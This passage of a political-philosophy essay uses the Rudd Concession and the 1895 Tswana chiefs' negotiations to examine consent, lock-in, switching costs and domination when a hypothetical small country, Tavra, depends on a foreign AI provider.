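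Rhodes did not think this mattered much. Cary quotes a letter of September 1889 in which he assured a colleague that people in London would now recognise their claim whatever the king did. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 March 1889 vol 333 cc1795-6* records a minister telling the House of Commons that Britain would advise Lobengula to give nobody a monopoly, but Lobengula had signed one more than four months earlier. Britain still granted Rhodes's company its charter that October. In any case, Lobengula had agreed to mining, and nothing in the concession made the company the government of his country.

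The Tswana chiefs knew much more about what they were refusing. They told Chamberlain that they had heard from the Shona and Ndebele living under the company, and that "these people do not like their rulers". When a reporter asked whether Rhodes's spoken assurances satisfied him, Khama replied that they would be worth nothing unless someone recorded them. He was right to want a record. In 1909, when the chiefs feared that Britain would transfer them to the new Union of South Africa, some of them appealed to the terms of 1895 as a "contract" with the queen, as Mmegi's *The 1909 Petitions* reports. Britain never made the transfer, though it had other reasons not to.

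Tavra's parliament can read its whole contract, but it cannot know what the service will be like after eight years of updates. By agreeing that the company may issue updates, parliament consents only very weakly to any particular one.

### What else they could have done

Khama, Sebele and Bathoen chose the queen over the company, but nobody offered them independence. *The Establishment Of The Protectorate (Part 27)* (Ramsay, 2015) quotes the official minutes of their last meeting with Chamberlain, who said he had little time and had to decide at once. Chamberlain had already cleared his terms with the company. The chiefs' missionary advisers called the result a "half loaf". The chiefs' choice is good evidence that they thought Rhodes would be worse, but hardly any that they wanted British rule.

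Consent can be valid even when there are few alternatives. A patient with only one hope of survival can still agree to the operation, but that agreement would count for less if the surgeon had driven every other doctor out of town. Chamberlain was in a similar position to that surgeon, because he controlled both of the chiefs' options. Tavra's agreement also counts for less if the company or its government drove other suppliers out. But if nobody else has managed to build a good system, the company has not wronged the Tavrans by being the only one to offer it.

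Roberts distinguishes convention consent, in which people go along with an arrangement they may not agree with, from endorsement consent, in which they accept someone's authority because they think it is justified. He argues that people who click to accept a technology company's terms usually give only convention consent, since they may have no real alternative or would find it hard to switch.

Governments can be in the same position. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone infected, but Apple's and Google's software made such apps hard to run. In May 2020 the companies released a tool that solved the problem, on condition that health authorities not use it to build central databases of infections. Britain and Germany accepted after struggling with their own designs. France refused and built its own app, but few people used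 it, and France replaced it within five months. The companies' condition may well have been better for privacy, but it settled a question of health policy for tens of millions of people whose governments had been inclined to decide it differently.

### Whether they can leave

Mill thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". We normally leave people's choices alone because we respect their liberty, and because a voluntary choice is evidence that the result is at least bearable to them. A man who sells himself uses his liberty to give up all further use of it. Staying is then no longer evidence that he finds his situation bearable, since he cannot leave.

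The argument applies less directly to countries. Mill accepts that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to limits on their freedom, but he thinks there should be some liberty to withdraw from almost any engagement, except perhaps those about money. A contract for software is largely about money, so he would probably hold Tavra to paying its bills. But the Rudd Concession went further by forbidding Lobengula to grant land or mining rights to anyone else without the holders' consent. It ended only if the holders fell three months behind with their payments, so only they could choose to end it.

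Leaving could become much harder for Tavra even if its contract contains a good right to leave. Suppose the foreign service raises Tavra's output by 2 percent in every year Tavra uses it, and a rival service would raise it by 1.5 percent. At first, Tavra can switch for nothing, so the provider can raise its price or impose other terms only until they cost Tavra 0.5 percent of output a year. Beyond that, Tavra does better with the rival.

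Some years later, hospital records, tax software and the training of thousands of officials all depend on the service. Switching would now cost a one-off 8 percent of a year's output, or 1 percent a year spread over eight years. Over that period, the rival is therefore worth only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 percent a year to Tavra. The provider can impose terms that cost Tavra up to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 percent a year before switching becomes worthwhile. That is three times the previous limit, although the provider has kept every promise and neither service has become better or worse.

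Even on the worst of these terms, Tavra is 0.5 percent a year better off than it would be without AI. But it would have been 1.5 percent better off if it had chosen the rival at the start. Whether the contract has been good for the Tavrans depends on which alternative we compare it with, and the same is true of colonial rule.

The example also shows why Mill cared about the freedom to leave. If Tavra stays in the first year on terms that cost 0.4 percent, this is good evidence that Tavrans think the service is the best available, but if it stays later on terms that cost 1.4 percent, they may regret having signed. A short-sighted government makes things worse, because a minister who looks only four years ahead would count the switching cost as 2 percent a year, more than the rival adds, and might accept terms that take nearly the whole benefit.

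Tavra could limit in advance how costly the provider can make its terms. If Tavra kept its records in a form that any supplier can read, and this cut the switching cost from 8 percent to 2, the provider could impose terms costing only 0.75 percent. Ministers will be tempted to skip this precaution because it would cost something every year and might never be needed.

A provider also has a fair claim to some protection. Mill notes that someone who encourages others to make plans around a promise takes on obligations to them. If the company built a data centre in Tavra because parliament had promised to use it for ten years, Tavra would owe it notice and perhaps compensation, but would not have to accept whatever terms the company set next.

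### Power that nobody has used

Suppose the provider is decent and never uses its extra power over Tavra. Many people would say that the Tavrans have nothing to complain about. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, disagree. They think that people subject to domination are unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and contrasts it with what Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of interference. Tavra has as much negative liberty as it did when it signed, but a republican would consider it less free because the provider could now do much more to it.

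Agreement doesn't alter this, since a man who sold himself to a kind master would still have a master. But republicans object only to power that the people subject to it cannot control. The provider's power over Tavra would trouble them less if Tavra could take a dispute to a court that neither side controlled and that could make the provider comply.

Some republicans doubt that a right to leave is enough. Workers who can quit any employer, but must work for somebody, still depend on employers as a group. Tavra is in a similar position if it can only move from one American company to another, because the American government could order both to cut it off. Hoeksema (2024) makes a similar republican criticism of the European Union in *Digital Sovereignty, the Private Sector, and a Social Republican Alternative*. He thinks its plans to regain control of the digital world rely too heavily on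 large technology companies, and he favours public media platforms and digital commons, which are resources that users share and manage together.

Public ownership would reduce the companies' power but increase the power of the government that runs the platform. That is an improvement if citizens can control their government. In the Emirates, or in Tavra under a general, people might reasonably prefer a profit-seeking foreign company to a ministry that wants to read their messages. A publicly owned platform would also need chips, which a foreign government could refuse to supply.

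Roberts reaches similar conclusions without relying on the idea of domination. He argues that control over a technology is legitimate only if the people it affects consent. Technology companies now have so much control over AI, and so little legitimacy, that he calls them only "quasi-sovereigns". He wants independent audits and rules that make companies disclose more, which would help the Tavrans see what they were agreeing to. But he also allows that good results can be a form of consent. That seems wrong, because even if good results give the Tavrans a reason to consent, they haven't consented until they agree.

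### Customers whom the leader needs

A simple reply to this worry about dependence is that nearly every country depends on others and that sellers need buyers. Even in Europe, few people who talk about digital sovereignty want to make everything at home. *Beyond sovereignty as authority* examines European policy on online platforms and semiconductors and finds that it is a broad economic, social and geopolitical project rather than an attempt at self-sufficiency.

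Part of the disagreement is about what "sovereignty" means. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes four meanings that states have given the word: control over what crosses their borders, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. A government that signs a contract for AI exercises its standing as a recognised state, but may also give up some control over its data. Its claim to be still sovereign and its critics' claim that it is less so can therefore both be true. The paper cites Stefano Calzati, a researcher who raises this issue about Kenya, where outside partners in digital projects may not share the country's interests.

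The reply is right that dependence by itself is not domination. If both sides would lose about as much from a break, neither can dictate to the other. But Tavra's 2 million users are 0.4 percent of a company's 500 million. If they left, the company would lose little, while Tavra would lose 8 percent of a year's output. The company's better reason to treat Tavra well is that other customers are watching. A country that has not yet signed would hesitate if it saw the company triple Tavra's bill. This protects Tavra quite well against open bullying, but much less against small changes that nobody abroad would hear about.

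It also gives little protection against the leader's government, which does not bear most of the cost when a company loses customers. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep selling to foreigners, and the US government stopped it.

Small countries could make the dependence more mutual by bargaining together. Fifty countries of Tavra's size would have a fifth of the company's users, and could refuse to sign unless every contract included fair notice of changes and help with moving to another supplier. They would have to do this before they all signed separately, because afterwards each would have its own difficulties in switching, and a threat to leave together would be much harder to believe.

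### Who is wronged, and by whom

For Ypi, an association between peoples is fair only if both sides agree to it and both have a say in its rules. Buying software does not normally create such an association, and a shop does not wrong its customers by denying them a vote. But if the company's terms determine whom Tavran police may search for, or which treatments Tavran hospitals may recommend, the company is making rules for Tavrans. On her account, it could wrong them by changing those rules without giving them a say, even though their parliament signed freely. Any government that ordered the change would share the blame. The remedy would be to give Tavrans a real say over later changes, with a neutral arbitrator for disputes. The Rudd Concession fails her test from the start, because the Shona never agreed and Lobengula probably agreed to something else, and a larger monthly payment would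 not have fixed this.

Stilz and Renzo would object less when Tavra signs the contract, since the Tavrans made the decision themselves. Renzo thinks that a country which gives in to pressure still makes its own choice, so a provider that uses Tavra's dependence to charge more may exploit the Tavrans without taking over their decisions. He would find it more serious if ministers came to follow recommendations that nobody in Tavra could check. Much of the blame would then lie with Tavra's own government for letting its officials lose the skill to check them. The company would share the blame if it had hidden how the system worked or shaped the advice to suit itself. Tavra would need people who can test the system, and a parliament that has to vote every few years on whether to renew the contract. Regular votes would also give later generations a say. Stilz thinks it matters whether Tavrans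 affirm their institutions while they live under them, and the Tavrans of 2060 will not have affirmed the arrangement just because Tavra signed a contract in 2026.

On Agrawal and Buchanan's account, dependence is not wrong in itself. Norway buys fighter aircraft from the United States, and nobody infers that Norwegians are unfit to govern themselves. The leader would wrong the Tavrans if it withheld a model because it assumed they could not be trusted with one, while supplying countries with worse records. It could remedy that insult only by publishing its criteria and applying them to everyone, including its own agencies and companies. A second supplier would not remedy it. On the same account, it would also be wrong to forbid the Tavrans, for their own good, to sign, since that too assumes that they cannot judge their own interests.
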